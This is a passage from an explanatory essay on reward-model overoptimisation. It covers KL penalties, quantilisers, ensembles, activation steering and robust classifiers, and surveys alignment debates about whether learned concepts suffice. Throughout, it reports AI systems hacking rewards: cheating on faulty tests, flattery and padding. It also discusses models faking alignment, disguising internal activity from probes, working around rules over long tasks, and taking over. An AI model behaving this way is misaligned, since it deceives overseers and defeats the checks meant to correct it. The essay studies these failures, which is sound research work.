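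|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain 10 points with almost no divergence by occasionally producing outputs that are enormously overrated, and no fixed penalty prevents this. With the light tail, the divergence required stays near 10 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso call the first outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. The name overstates the result, because the policy still behaves almost exactly like the base policy and the optimisation leaves its true value about the same as before.

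They also prove that weakening the penalty raises true value without limit if true value has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of true value.

They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. Scores for text from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails, but the larger reward model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

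These results make the heavy-tailed failure unlikely for those two models, but they don't show that a KL penalty is enough. The positive result also requires independent errors, and Kwa and colleagues say that real errors don't seem to be independent. The fall in the gold score in Gao and colleagues' curves is further evidence of this, since light-tailed, independent errors would not have caused it. Kwa and colleagues also note that training may never find the policies in their proof, which are only some of the many that earn a high score.

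### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, the lead author of the paper with the printed sandwich, proposed a stricter limit in 2016. A quantiliser ranks the base policy's possible answers by score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its base probability. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the base probability of an answer $y$, the quantiliser's probability $\pi_q(y)$ is zero or at most $\pi_0(y)/q$. For any cost $c(y)$ that is never negative, it follows that

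$$\sum_y \pi_q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,c(y).$$

The expected cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times the base policy's expected cost. Suppose a programming model deletes a user's files in one answer out of 100,000. A quantiliser with $q = 1\%$ that uses this model as its base policy deletes them in at most one answer out of 1,000, even if the reward model gives those answers high scores. The bound holds even if nobody knows in advance which answers are dangerous.

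A KL limit is much looser. This quantiliser has a divergence of $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats. A policy restricted only to 4.6 nats of divergence could delete the files in about 46% of its answers. The quantiliser limits the factor by which each answer's probability can increase, whereas a KL limit restricts only the average logarithm of that factor.

Quantilisers also do well in the earlier example, where the base policy gives an easy answer 5% of the time and a genuine one 0.1% of the time, and an odd string one time in a billion has the highest score:

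| $q$ | Easy answer | Genuine answer | Odd string | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1% | one in 100 million | 49% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | one in 10 million | none |
| 0.1% | none | almost 100% | one in a million | none |
| one in a billion | none | none | 100% | none |

With $q = 0.1\%$, the policy nearly always gives the genuine answer, which no KL penalty achieved in that example. The quantiliser uses only the ranking, so it makes no difference whether the odd string outscores the genuine answer by a whole point or a hundredth. But, like a KL penalty, a quantiliser can improve the genuine answer's odds against the easy one only if the genuine answer scores higher.

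The protection has drawbacks. At $q = 0.1\%$, a system needs about 1,000 samples for each answer it returns, and it has to ignore anything the base policy would almost never do, including brilliant solutions. Choosing $q$ is also difficult, because a cautious value favours the easy answer here. The bound also weakens over a series of decisions, as it did for a batch of a hundred burritos.

Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar guarantee. It can only return one of its $n$ samples, so no answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely as in a single sample. This guarantee is reassuring when $n$ is 16 but gives almost no protection when $n$ is 60,000.

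### Discounting uncertain scores

Another approach allows strong optimisation but lowers scores that seem unreliable. Reward models with different random starting points often disagree about unfamiliar answers, so developers can train several and treat disagreement as a warning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues tried two cautious ways of combining the scores. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a penalty for the variance among the scores. Suppose there are four reward models and the penalty is a tenth of the variance:

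| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.8, 2.0, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Odd answer that one model overrates | 0, 1, 2, 7 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Easy answer that all four overrate | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A plain average still ranks the odd answer above the good one. Both cautious scores reverse this order, but neither corrects for the easy answer.

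*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Coste's group used ensembles to reduce reward hacking in experiments like Gao's. But according to the paper, Jacob Eisenstein's group found that policies still exploit irrelevant features when every member of the ensemble rewards them. This is the main weakness of ensembles as a defence against easy instances. If human raters liked long answers, every reward model trained on their choices is likely to overrate length. Ensembles also need several reward models to score each answer, and they discourage good answers that are unusual.

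Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, try to get the benefit of several models while running only one. They copy parts of a language model's network into eight "experts". One expert is always active, and a router chooses which others to use for each token. After training the model on human preferences, they average the experts' parameters into a single reward model of ordinary size.

Fu and Xue tested UMM-RM with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. When a small policy trained against an ordinary reward model, its gold score rose early and then collapsed. With UMM-RM, the score rose higher, then declined but stayed well above the ordinary model's result. The UMM-RM versions that used four or six of the routed experts during training also generally did better than ensembles of four reward models. But the reward models in this comparison were weak. On pairs from a test of helpfulness, the ordinary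 one agreed with people only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the best UMM-RM version agreed 57.6% of the time. Averaging the experts may not explain the improvement. With six routed experts active, the gold score generally kept rising when Fu and Xue left the experts separate, while the averaged model reached a higher peak and then declined.

Ono and colleagues' own method, SignCert-PO, needs only one reward model. Since GRPO and similar algorithms reinforce the answers that score above their group's average, the worst mistakes are those that put an answer on the wrong side of it. The method calculates how little the reward model would have to change to move an answer across. If $A_j$ is the score of answer $j$ minus the group average, $h_j$ is the reward model's internal vector for that answer, and $\bar{h}$ is the average vector, the smallest such change to the model's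 final layer has size

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar{h}\|}.$$

Training then multiplies the answer's usual influence by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets the amount of caution. Suppose two answers both score 0.6 above average and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If one answer's vector is 2 units from the average vector, $\Delta_j$ is 0.3 and the answer keeps two thirds of its influence. If the other answer's vector is 12 units away, $\Delta_j$ is 0.05 and the multiplier is −1, so training makes that answer less likely despite its high score.

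In tests on summaries and general instructions, SignCert-PO had a higher win rate than the other methods in most settings, as judged by a gold model. It works best on unusual answers whose vectors lie far from the rest of the group, but an easily produced answer with an ordinary vector and a confidently high score keeps nearly all of its influence. The calculation also considers changes only to the final layer, so it misses errors in how earlier layers represent an answer.

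### Supported answers and bounded scores

A KL penalty discourages all movement away from the base policy, including movement between answers that the reward model can score accurately. A support constraint rules out only answers that the available data do not cover, so the policy can move freely among the rest. Examples include behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), a method from 2025, and the similarity thresholds that DyRAMO uses for molecules.

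In the example with the odd string, suppose the constraint excludes every answer with a base probability below one in a million. That removes the string but keeps the easy and genuine answers, so a weak KL penalty makes the genuine answer the most likely, as it did before we added the string.

Defining what the data cover is harder for real text. Almost any 300-word answer has a tiny probability, so a probability threshold on whole answers would exclude nearly all of them. A threshold on each word is workable, but a sequence of plausible words can still form a strange answer. Measuring similarity to the data in representation space avoids both problems, but only if the space separates good answers from bad ones. Every version of the constraint also excludes good answers that are unlike anything in the data.

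Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward function prevents the heavy-tailed failure they describe. If no answer can score above 1, an answer that the policy gives once in 100,000 times can add at most 0.00001 to the average score. If developers instead cap only the policy's average score, a few enormous scores can bring the average close to the cap with almost no increase in divergence. The policy can then gain little reward by improving its other answers.

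One natural way to bound a score is to use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert it into the predicted chance that the answer beats a fixed reference answer. With a reference score of zero, the easy answer's 1.8 becomes 0.858, the genuine answer's 2.0 becomes 0.881 and the odd string's 3.0 becomes 0.953. The string's lead over the genuine answer was five times the genuine answer's lead over the easy one, and is now about three times. As a result, the genuine answer is the most likely of the three when the penalty coefficient is in a narrow range, between about 0.0052 and 0.0058. Before the conversion, no coefficient made it the most likely.

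Bounding the reward reduces the gain from extreme scores but doesn't change the ranking, so strong enough optimisation still leads to a strange string that scores highly. It also brings the scores of good and excellent answers closer together, which weakens the training signal for improving answers that are already good.

### Steering the policy's internal activity

Developers can also leave the reward and the training alone, and intervene in the finished policy. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, studied Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks with deliberately faulty tests, which a program can pass only by cheating. They compared the model's internal activity in passages where it was hacking with passages where it declined to, and took the difference as a direction $v$ of length 1. While the model reasons,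 they cap its activity $h$ along this direction:

$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; v \cdot h - \tau)\, v.$$

If the threshold $\tau$ is 4, activity of 7 along the direction falls to 4, while activity of 2 stays the same. Most of the model's reasoning is therefore unchanged. Meek and colleagues report that this greatly reduced hacking with little loss of ability, and that directions from programming tasks also worked in other kinds of task.

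The method needs only a few dozen labelled transcripts, but someone has to recognise the hacking in them. It probably works better on deliberate cheating than on habits such as flattery or padding, which may not involve a decision. The researchers did not train the model against the cap, and they warn against doing so because a capable model can learn to disguise its internal activity.

### Easy instances that are already common

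Most of these limits assume that dangerous answers are rare in the base policy. Gibberish that happens to score well is rare, but the base policy already produces many easy instances quite often, such as long answers, agreement with the user and empty introductory phrases.

If a policy comes to give only one answer, and that answer had base probability $p$, its divergence is $\log(1/p)$. For the three answers in the example, this gives:

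| Answer | Base probability | Divergence if the policy always gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy answer | 5% | 3.0 nats |
| Genuine answer | 0.1% | 6.9 nats |
| Odd string | one in a billion | 20.7 nats |

A limit of 3 nats rules out a policy that always gives the odd string, but not one that always gives the easy answer. Under this limit, a policy could give the genuine answer at most about 53% of the time. The limit therefore restricts the genuine answer, which the designers want, more than the easy answer, which they are trying to prevent. Tightening the limit helps only slowly, since half a nat still lets the policy give the easy answer 38% of the time and leaves little room for real improvement.

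Measurements of divergence can also give false reassurance. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the usual formula for the divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, is only an upper limit. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.7 nats, however many samples the system draws, while the formula gives 5.9 for a thousand samples. Similarly, if the highest-scoring output is an easy answer with a base probability of 5%, the true divergence levels off at 3 nats because the system now returns almost nothing but that answer. A developer who saw the divergence level off might conclude that the policy had stopped changing at a safe distance from the base model.

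The other limits have the same weakness. A quantiliser with $q = 5\%$ can make the easy answer up to twenty times as likely, so an answer that starts at 5% can rise to 100%. A support constraint allows the answer because the data contain many examples of it. For the same reason, the members of an ensemble have all been trained on similar answers, and if raters liked those answers, the members will all give them high scores.

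Developers can do more about such instances by making them rarer in the base policy before they optimise it. In the *Countdown-Code* experiments, only 1.2% of the fine-tuning solutions were cheats. A model that copied that share exactly would have to move only 4.4 nats from the base policy to cheat every time. Most of the models trained without such examples never learned to cheat, so removing cheats from the fine-tuning data may prevent cheating better than any limit on how far the policy moves afterwards.

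## Whether better learned concepts remove the problem

Every limit on optimisation also blocks some good outputs, so developers could drop the limits if learned concepts became accurate enough. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, replies to the argument that advanced AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk") to humanity. She gives a reason to expect such accuracy, because she thinks the argument underestimates how well networks learn from examples.

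### Noses and boredom

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a goal which leaves out one part of what people care about can lead to a terrible result. A goal that left out boredom, for example, might be best satisfied by repeating one perfect moment forever. Grace answers that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Yet networks trained on photographs learn to include the nose, which a child drawing from memory may forget. Almost none of the computer-generated faces she saw on the website This Person Does Not Exist were obviously misshapen.

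She suspects that the fragility argument made more sense when people expected to write human values down by hand and could easily omit some. A system that learns from plenty of data is more likely to get all of them slightly wrong than to omit any. Those small errors may be acceptable, since people's values also differ. People probably learn many of their values from examples, so an AI trained on human examples might end up with values no further from any one person's than other people's are. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to share the intended values during training, since its real goals could be almost anything.

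Grace has in mind the concept of human values as a whole, rather than a stand-in such as smiles. A network that learned this concept well enough would give low scores to both false positives and marginal members.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that her objections either already have answers or disappear when one states the case for AI risk slightly differently. Other critics have restated the point about faces by asking what a system does with a concept after learning it.

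### A typical face and a highest-scoring face

A face generator turns random noise into pictures that resemble its training data. Replacing the noise with zeros in StyleGAN2-ADA, a well-known generator, produces an ordinary face. The generator draws a picture $x$ from a distribution $p(x)$, while an AI that pursues a goal searches for the $x$ that maximises $s(x)$, a score used to judge results. The distribution can be excellent even if the score is badly wrong about pictures that the generator almost never produces.

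Suppose one generated picture in 10,000 is green goo, and a face recogniser scores the goo above every real face. A single generated picture will almost certainly show a face, but someone who generates 50,000 pictures and keeps the highest-scoring one will get goo more than 99% of the time.

Defenders of the analogy reply that a system can use both functions. Image generators often use a classifier for guidance, which amounts roughly to sampling from

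$$p(x)\,e^{s(x)/\beta}.$$

This is the same formula as for a policy trained under a KL penalty, with the generator as the base policy. A planner could similarly sample from plausible futures and favour those that score well. Developers would then improve the generator and the score together.

The critics answer that guidance works by giving up some score in exchange for typicality. This loses little for faces, which are common in the training data, but many good futures would look very strange from the present. One critic predicts that if a generator were trained on every kind of image except faces, and a classifier then steered it towards faces, it would be very difficult or impossible to get good faces that aren't nightmarish. Getting good faces easily would be strong evidence for the optimists, because the score would have led the generator to something useful outside its training data.

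Grace's evidence establishes that networks can learn complicated concepts without leaving out whole parts of them. It leaves open what happens when somebody maximises such a concept, which can be tested fairly directly with image classifiers.

### Robustly trained image classifiers

In 2014, maximising a classifier's score mostly produced images of static or abstract patterns. In 2019, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues maximised the score of a classifier trained to resist small changes to its inputs, and got images that people could recognise. Gradient ascent can find high scores in both cases, so the training method matters more here than the search.

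Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, explains the method and reviews the evidence for it. Zack Davis's "squiggles" are places where a learned boundary departs from the human one. Aleksander Madry and colleagues tried to remove them by choosing the network's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

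Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, and $L$ the loss, which is high when the network is wrong. Inside the brackets, an attacker looks for the change $\delta$, of size at most $\epsilon$, that raises the loss most. The attacker takes gradient steps on the pixels and shrinks the change whenever it exceeds $\epsilon$. Training then adjusts the network to classify the altered image correctly, and the cycle repeats. This usually takes a larger network than ordinary training, because the decision boundary has to go around a small ball of images instead of a single point.

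On handwritten digits, Madry's network did not fail badly until the changes reached a size of about 4, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Changes that large no longer resembled noise. To raise the score for "3", the attacker had to make the image look more like a 3, which it did by deleting the middle left of an 8. It also deleted part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4.

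Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo tested people as well. They trained classifiers to resist changes of size 1, 3 or 10 in colour photographs, then attacked the classifiers with changes of up to size 30. Two photographs in the collection typically differ by about 130, so the attacker could move an image less than a quarter of the way to another. The attacks also changed the categories people reported after seeing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of size 30 had no such effect.

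As Davis points out, this suggests that the network and the viewers were seeing much the same animals. But it also limits what a better concept can do, because the closer a learned concept comes to human judgement, the more its remaining errors are ones that people make too. For instance, a concept that perfectly copied the judgement of OpenAI's evaluators would still reward the robot hand's fake grasp.

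### Why a nearly perfect classifier can still fail

There are competing explanations for the squiggles. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that a network trained only on wrongly labelled images that had been altered to fool a classifier still did well on ordinary test images. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to predict the category, even though people don't notice them. On this view the learner has learned to predict the labels, as it was trained to do, and developers have to tell it which patterns to ignore.

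Justin Gilmer and colleagues found a failure that has more to do with geometry. They trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million new ones. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid with most axes the wrong length, so it still misclassified some points on the spheres.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose the points have 500 coordinates, and the network calculates

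$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} a_i x_i^2$$

and answers "outer sphere" if the result is above 1. It would be right about every point if all the $a_i$ were between 0.59 and 1. Let half of them be 1.1 and the other half 0.5, so that every single one is wrong. For a random point, the errors cancel. The sum is close to 0.8 on the inner sphere and close to 1.35 on the outer one, and both answers are correct. A random point that fooled the network would have to be more than ten standard deviations from the average. But an optimiser can put all of a point's length on one axis. If that axis has $a_i = 1.1$, the sum on the inner sphere is 1.1, and the network answers "outer".

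Even when a network passes every test on examples from the right distribution, a search can still find mistakes on that distribution. Collecting more random examples would hardly help, but training on examples that an attacker found probably would.

This bears on a 2018 disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Yudkowsky predicted that when people were trying to build general AI, powerful intelligences would still be able to find squiggles in any competitive form of supervised learning, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a bigger network and more data than classifying most of them, and that adversarial training would probably succeed with enough of both. Davis considers the results with human viewers a clue in Christiano's favour. That seems right for small changes to photographs,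 but Madry's networks remained vulnerable to some other kinds of attack, and some of the altered digits still contained meaningless specks.

A commenter on Davis's essay doubted that adversarial training would work for an AI that plans in the world. The method needs a list of permitted attacks, and it assumes that an image very close to a labelled one has the same label. Nobody can draw up such a list for a planner that may do anything, and most of the situations it could bring about are not close to any labelled example. People could label those situations one by one, but that would be slow, and people can be fooled too.

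### The same test for reward models

Robust training aims to guarantee that an input keeps its label when it is changed by no more than a given distance. This guarantee is much harder to state for reward models because text has no good equivalent of a small change in pixels. Adding the word "not" can reverse what an answer claims, while a paraphrase may replace nearly every word and preserve the meaning.

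The attacks by Bukharin and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues suggest that reward models are currently closer to the image classifiers of 2014 than to Madry's. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues attacked gave low scores to random gibberish but not to optimised gibberish, the same contrast as between typical and highest-scoring faces. A benchmark such as *RewardBench 2* can miss this failure because it tests how a reward model ranks existing answers.

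Larger reward models and adversarial training have so far delayed reward hacking but not prevented it. There would be much better reason to expect the image results to hold for language if someone optimised hard against a reward model, with no KL penalty, and people judged the highest-scoring answers to be excellent.

Steven Byrnes studies how AI might work if it used the same learning algorithms as the brain. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he asserts that strong optimisation against a language model's reward model finds strange answers unlike its training data. He gives this as a reason not to use a trained classifier as the reward for a more powerful kind of AI. He imagines a researcher replying that such failures are harmless, because the policy just prints "bean bean bean". Byrnes accepts this for present language models, because they get most of their abilities from imitating human text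 and become less capable when pushed far from it. But he expects future systems to get their abilities from reinforcement learning itself. Restraining the optimisation would then make them weaker, and an unrestrained system could pursue a faulty reward competently.

### Learning from a reward or aiming at it

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that Yudkowsky's smiley-face objection assumes too much about what training produces. In his view, reward makes a system more likely to think in whatever ways have earned reward so far, but it doesn't usually produce an agent that wants to maximize the reward function's output. He doubts that Hibbard's scheme would have worked, but he thinks Yudkowsky's objection doesn't show that it would fail.

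In Pope's example, a person eats ice cream, their brain's reward circuits respond, and they become more inclined to seek it out. If eating it had never brought a reward, they would not have developed a taste for it. He therefore advises against rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, especially when the reward is a learned function and nobody knows exactly what it rewards.

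Pope's account distinguishes easy instances that occur during training from those that don't. When a judge accepts a near-empty response, reinforcement learning makes such responses more common, even if the policy doesn't aim for a high score. His argument therefore doesn't rule out this kind of reward hacking. It does apply to molecular smileys, which no AI has ever been rewarded for making. To produce them, an AI would have to search deliberately for unfamiliar ways to score highly, and Pope claims that ordinary training rarely creates that motive.

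He also denies that a system's values have to withstand every possible input. Torture or starvation could make almost anybody act badly, but most people try to avoid both. An AI that knew it had such weaknesses could also avoid situations that trigger them. He argues that an alignment method that works 99% of the time is close to a full solution, whereas in computer security attackers soon find the other 1%. This is plausible for values that an AI already has, but much less so for a fixed reward model during training, because the optimiser keeps finding the model's errors.

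Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, draws design advice from a similar idea. He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares only about choosing plans his mother would rate highly. At first they behave alike. As the second child learns more about his mother, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and overrates plans involving the teacher, so he spends more time near the gym. If he became superintelligent, he would look for an argument or a string of symbols that made her give an enormous rating. The first child has no reason to look for one, because it wouldn't involve any work.

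Turner concludes that developers shouldn't build an agent that searches for whatever an evaluator rates highest, however good the evaluator is. He observes that a superintelligent search would find flaws in an evaluator even for a simple goal, such as making diamonds, planting flowers or playing noughts and crosses, so the complexity of human values can't be the main cause of the difficulty. Developers can still use an evaluator in training, as long as the agent comes to care about, say, diamonds and not the evaluator's verdict on them.

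This addresses false positives but does much less about marginal members. A child who cared about smiles for their own sake might still wire faces into smiling, because the faces really would smile. It also relies on the agent searching only modestly, because the agent compares plans using its own concept of a diamond, which has errors too. Turner accepts that if an agent compared every possible plan by how strongly each one activated a "diamond" concept, it would find things that activate the concept without being diamonds.

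Turner thinks that real planners can escape the worst of this because they consider few options. Under the earlier formula for scores inflated by selection, with a standard deviation of 1 for true value and 0.5 for error, the highest-scoring of three plans is overrated by about 0.19 on average, and the highest-scoring of a thousand by about 0.72. Turner's view would look much weaker if agents trained to care about an outcome began to choose fakes of it as they became able to compare more plans.

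### Tolerating error in what an AI does

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith grants much of the pessimists' case. He accepts that if an AI has slightly wrong long-term goals and optimises the world for them extremely hard, the result will be roughly worthless to people. He concludes that developers shouldn't try to build such an AI and should aim for one that follows instructions safely, without resisting correction or seizing power.

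The most important motives are then about actions. An AI with a rule against lying refuses any action that involves a lie, even if refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. An AI that follows instructions in this way doesn't try to maximise how much it follows instructions in the future, so the chance to keep obeying people gives it no reason to stop them from shutting it down.

Carlsmith thinks this tolerates more error because the rule only has to work on the dangerous choices the AI meets. He compares it to image classifiers, which are reliable enough for many uses, even on somewhat unfamiliar pictures, although an attacker can fool them. Developers can also reduce the number of dangerous choices by restricting what the AI can do.

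The tolerable error rate depends on whether the AI looks for exceptions. Suppose a rule wrongly permits 1% of harmful actions. If the AI considers one harmful action, the rule will stop it 99% of the time. If the AI is pursuing a difficult long-term task and tries 500 variations, the chance that the rule permits at least one is 99.3%, assuming its errors are independent. This is the nearest unblocked strategy problem in a new setting. Carlsmith lists it among the problems his reply does not solve, and he agrees that many commercial tasks will require AI systems to pursue long-term results.

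His proposal limits the damage from both false positives and marginal members, since an AI that refuses to take control of people won't wire their faces, whether or not the wired faces count as smiles. But a rule against seizing power wouldn't prevent milder cases such as flattery, padding and poor pictures with the right number of turtles. Evidence that AI systems follow such rules on short tasks but routinely find ways around them on long ones would count heavily against his proposal.

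### Giving value to a concept directly

Byrnes has considered doing without the evaluator. In his model of a brain-like AI, one part produces thoughts, and another assigns each thought a value that determines how appealing the thought is. The value of a complex thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts. A person who comes to love the moon, perhaps because someone they admire loves it, will also start to like moon posters and dislike the idea of a villain blowing up the moon.

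Developers could wait until an AI had learned the concept "human flourishing" from human language, find the internal activity that corresponds to it, and assign that activity a very high value. They could give everything else a value of zero, then let useful habits gain some value as the AI learned that they contributed to flourishing.

Byrnes argues that the AI wouldn't deceive itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge the plan to do so by its current values. Somebody who loves the moon won't tape a paper circle to the ceiling and decide to believe it is the moon, because that does nothing for the real one. This is a good answer for fakes that the AI recognises as fakes. But a commenter objected that if you can't tell the moon from the paper, then what you call caring about the moon is caring about the paper. Byrnes's plan therefore depends on whether developers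 have found activity in the AI that represents flourishing itself and not talk about it, so he proposes extra checks on the AI's internal workings.

Flourishing is also a better target than smiling in borderline cases, since few people would say that somebody whose face was wired into a smile was flourishing. But Byrnes calls the concept a not very coherent bundle of associations, and admits that he can't predict what would happen as the AI learned more and the associations stopped occurring together. The AI might, for instance, stop people from changing into something that no longer resembled its idea of a human. He says that the plan might lead to a world better than today's, but that he has no strong reason to believe either that it would work or that it wouldn't. Researchers could learn more from a small trial in which they raised the value of a concept in a trained agent. If the agent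 then pursued words and pictures associated with the concept, the plan would look much worse.

Byrnes is pessimistic about alignment in general, but in *Foom & Doom 2* he gives a reason why the target may be wider than Yudkowsky believes. An AI could want to hand power to some person, institution or long process of reflection and accept the result, so it wouldn't have to know what the best future is. But the concept of "handing over power" also has easily produced instances, such as handing it to a sham institution.

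### What an AI would like best

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares locate the problem in the AI itself rather than in the reward. As Carlsmith summarises their argument, current methods produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to high reward in training. The world such a system would most want would contain almost nothing that people value, and a superintelligence would be able to take over and create that world.

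If they are right, a better reward model doesn't solve the problem, because the AI's preferences needn't match even an accurate reward. False positives and marginal members are defined by the concept that designers tried to teach, whereas the AI would be making easy instances of what it prefers. Yudkowsky gave an example in a podcast interview, stressing that it was a wild guess. A system trained very hard to predict people might come to like tiny things that meet its definition of a human but are much easier to predict than people.

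Pope replied that predicting text is something language models do, not something they want. The human visual system constantly predicts what it will see next, but people don't sit in dark rooms to make the predictions easier. He later said he had overstated this, because some of the brain's rewards may depend on how predictable the surroundings are.

Yudkowsky has also used ice cream to illustrate how odd a favourite can be. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, salt and fat, and he said ice cream supplied more of them together than anything in the ancestral environment. A critic pointed out that this is false, because early humans had both honey and animal fat. An equal mixture of the two is about 41% sugar and 50% fat, while ice cream is about 20% sugar and 10% fat. Yudkowsky conceded the point and argued that it strengthened the analogy, because people's favourite depends on things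 like being cold rather than melted, which hardly anyone could have predicted from what evolution had rewarded. The correction supports his claim that favourites are hard to predict. It weakens the simpler claim that an optimiser goes to the extreme of whatever its training rewarded, since people could easily eat foods with more sugar and fat than ice cream and mostly don't want to.

Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that AI systems have strange drives, but he disputes the inference that these drives lead to catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that among many complicated preferences at least one will probably be impossible to satisfy fully, so the AI will always want more resources. He replies that they haven't shown that an AI will have so many separate preferences. Even an AI that always wants more resources might not seize them, because its aversion to harmful methods or to the risk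 of failure may be stronger. Their conclusion follows more easily if the AI can take over the world with almost no effort or risk, which might be true of a superintelligence but not necessarily of earlier systems.

It is hard to say what observation would refute Yudkowsky and Soares in advance, but a capable system that kept choosing ordinary ways to satisfy its preferences, despite having plenty of odd ones, would be evidence against them. Carlsmith already sees some evidence of this kind in how well present systems behave in situations somewhat unlike their training. He expects Yudkowsky and Soares to answer that the situations that matter most differ in important ways. But he thinks anyone who treats an AI's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard should also treat its good behaviour there as evidence that alignment is easier.
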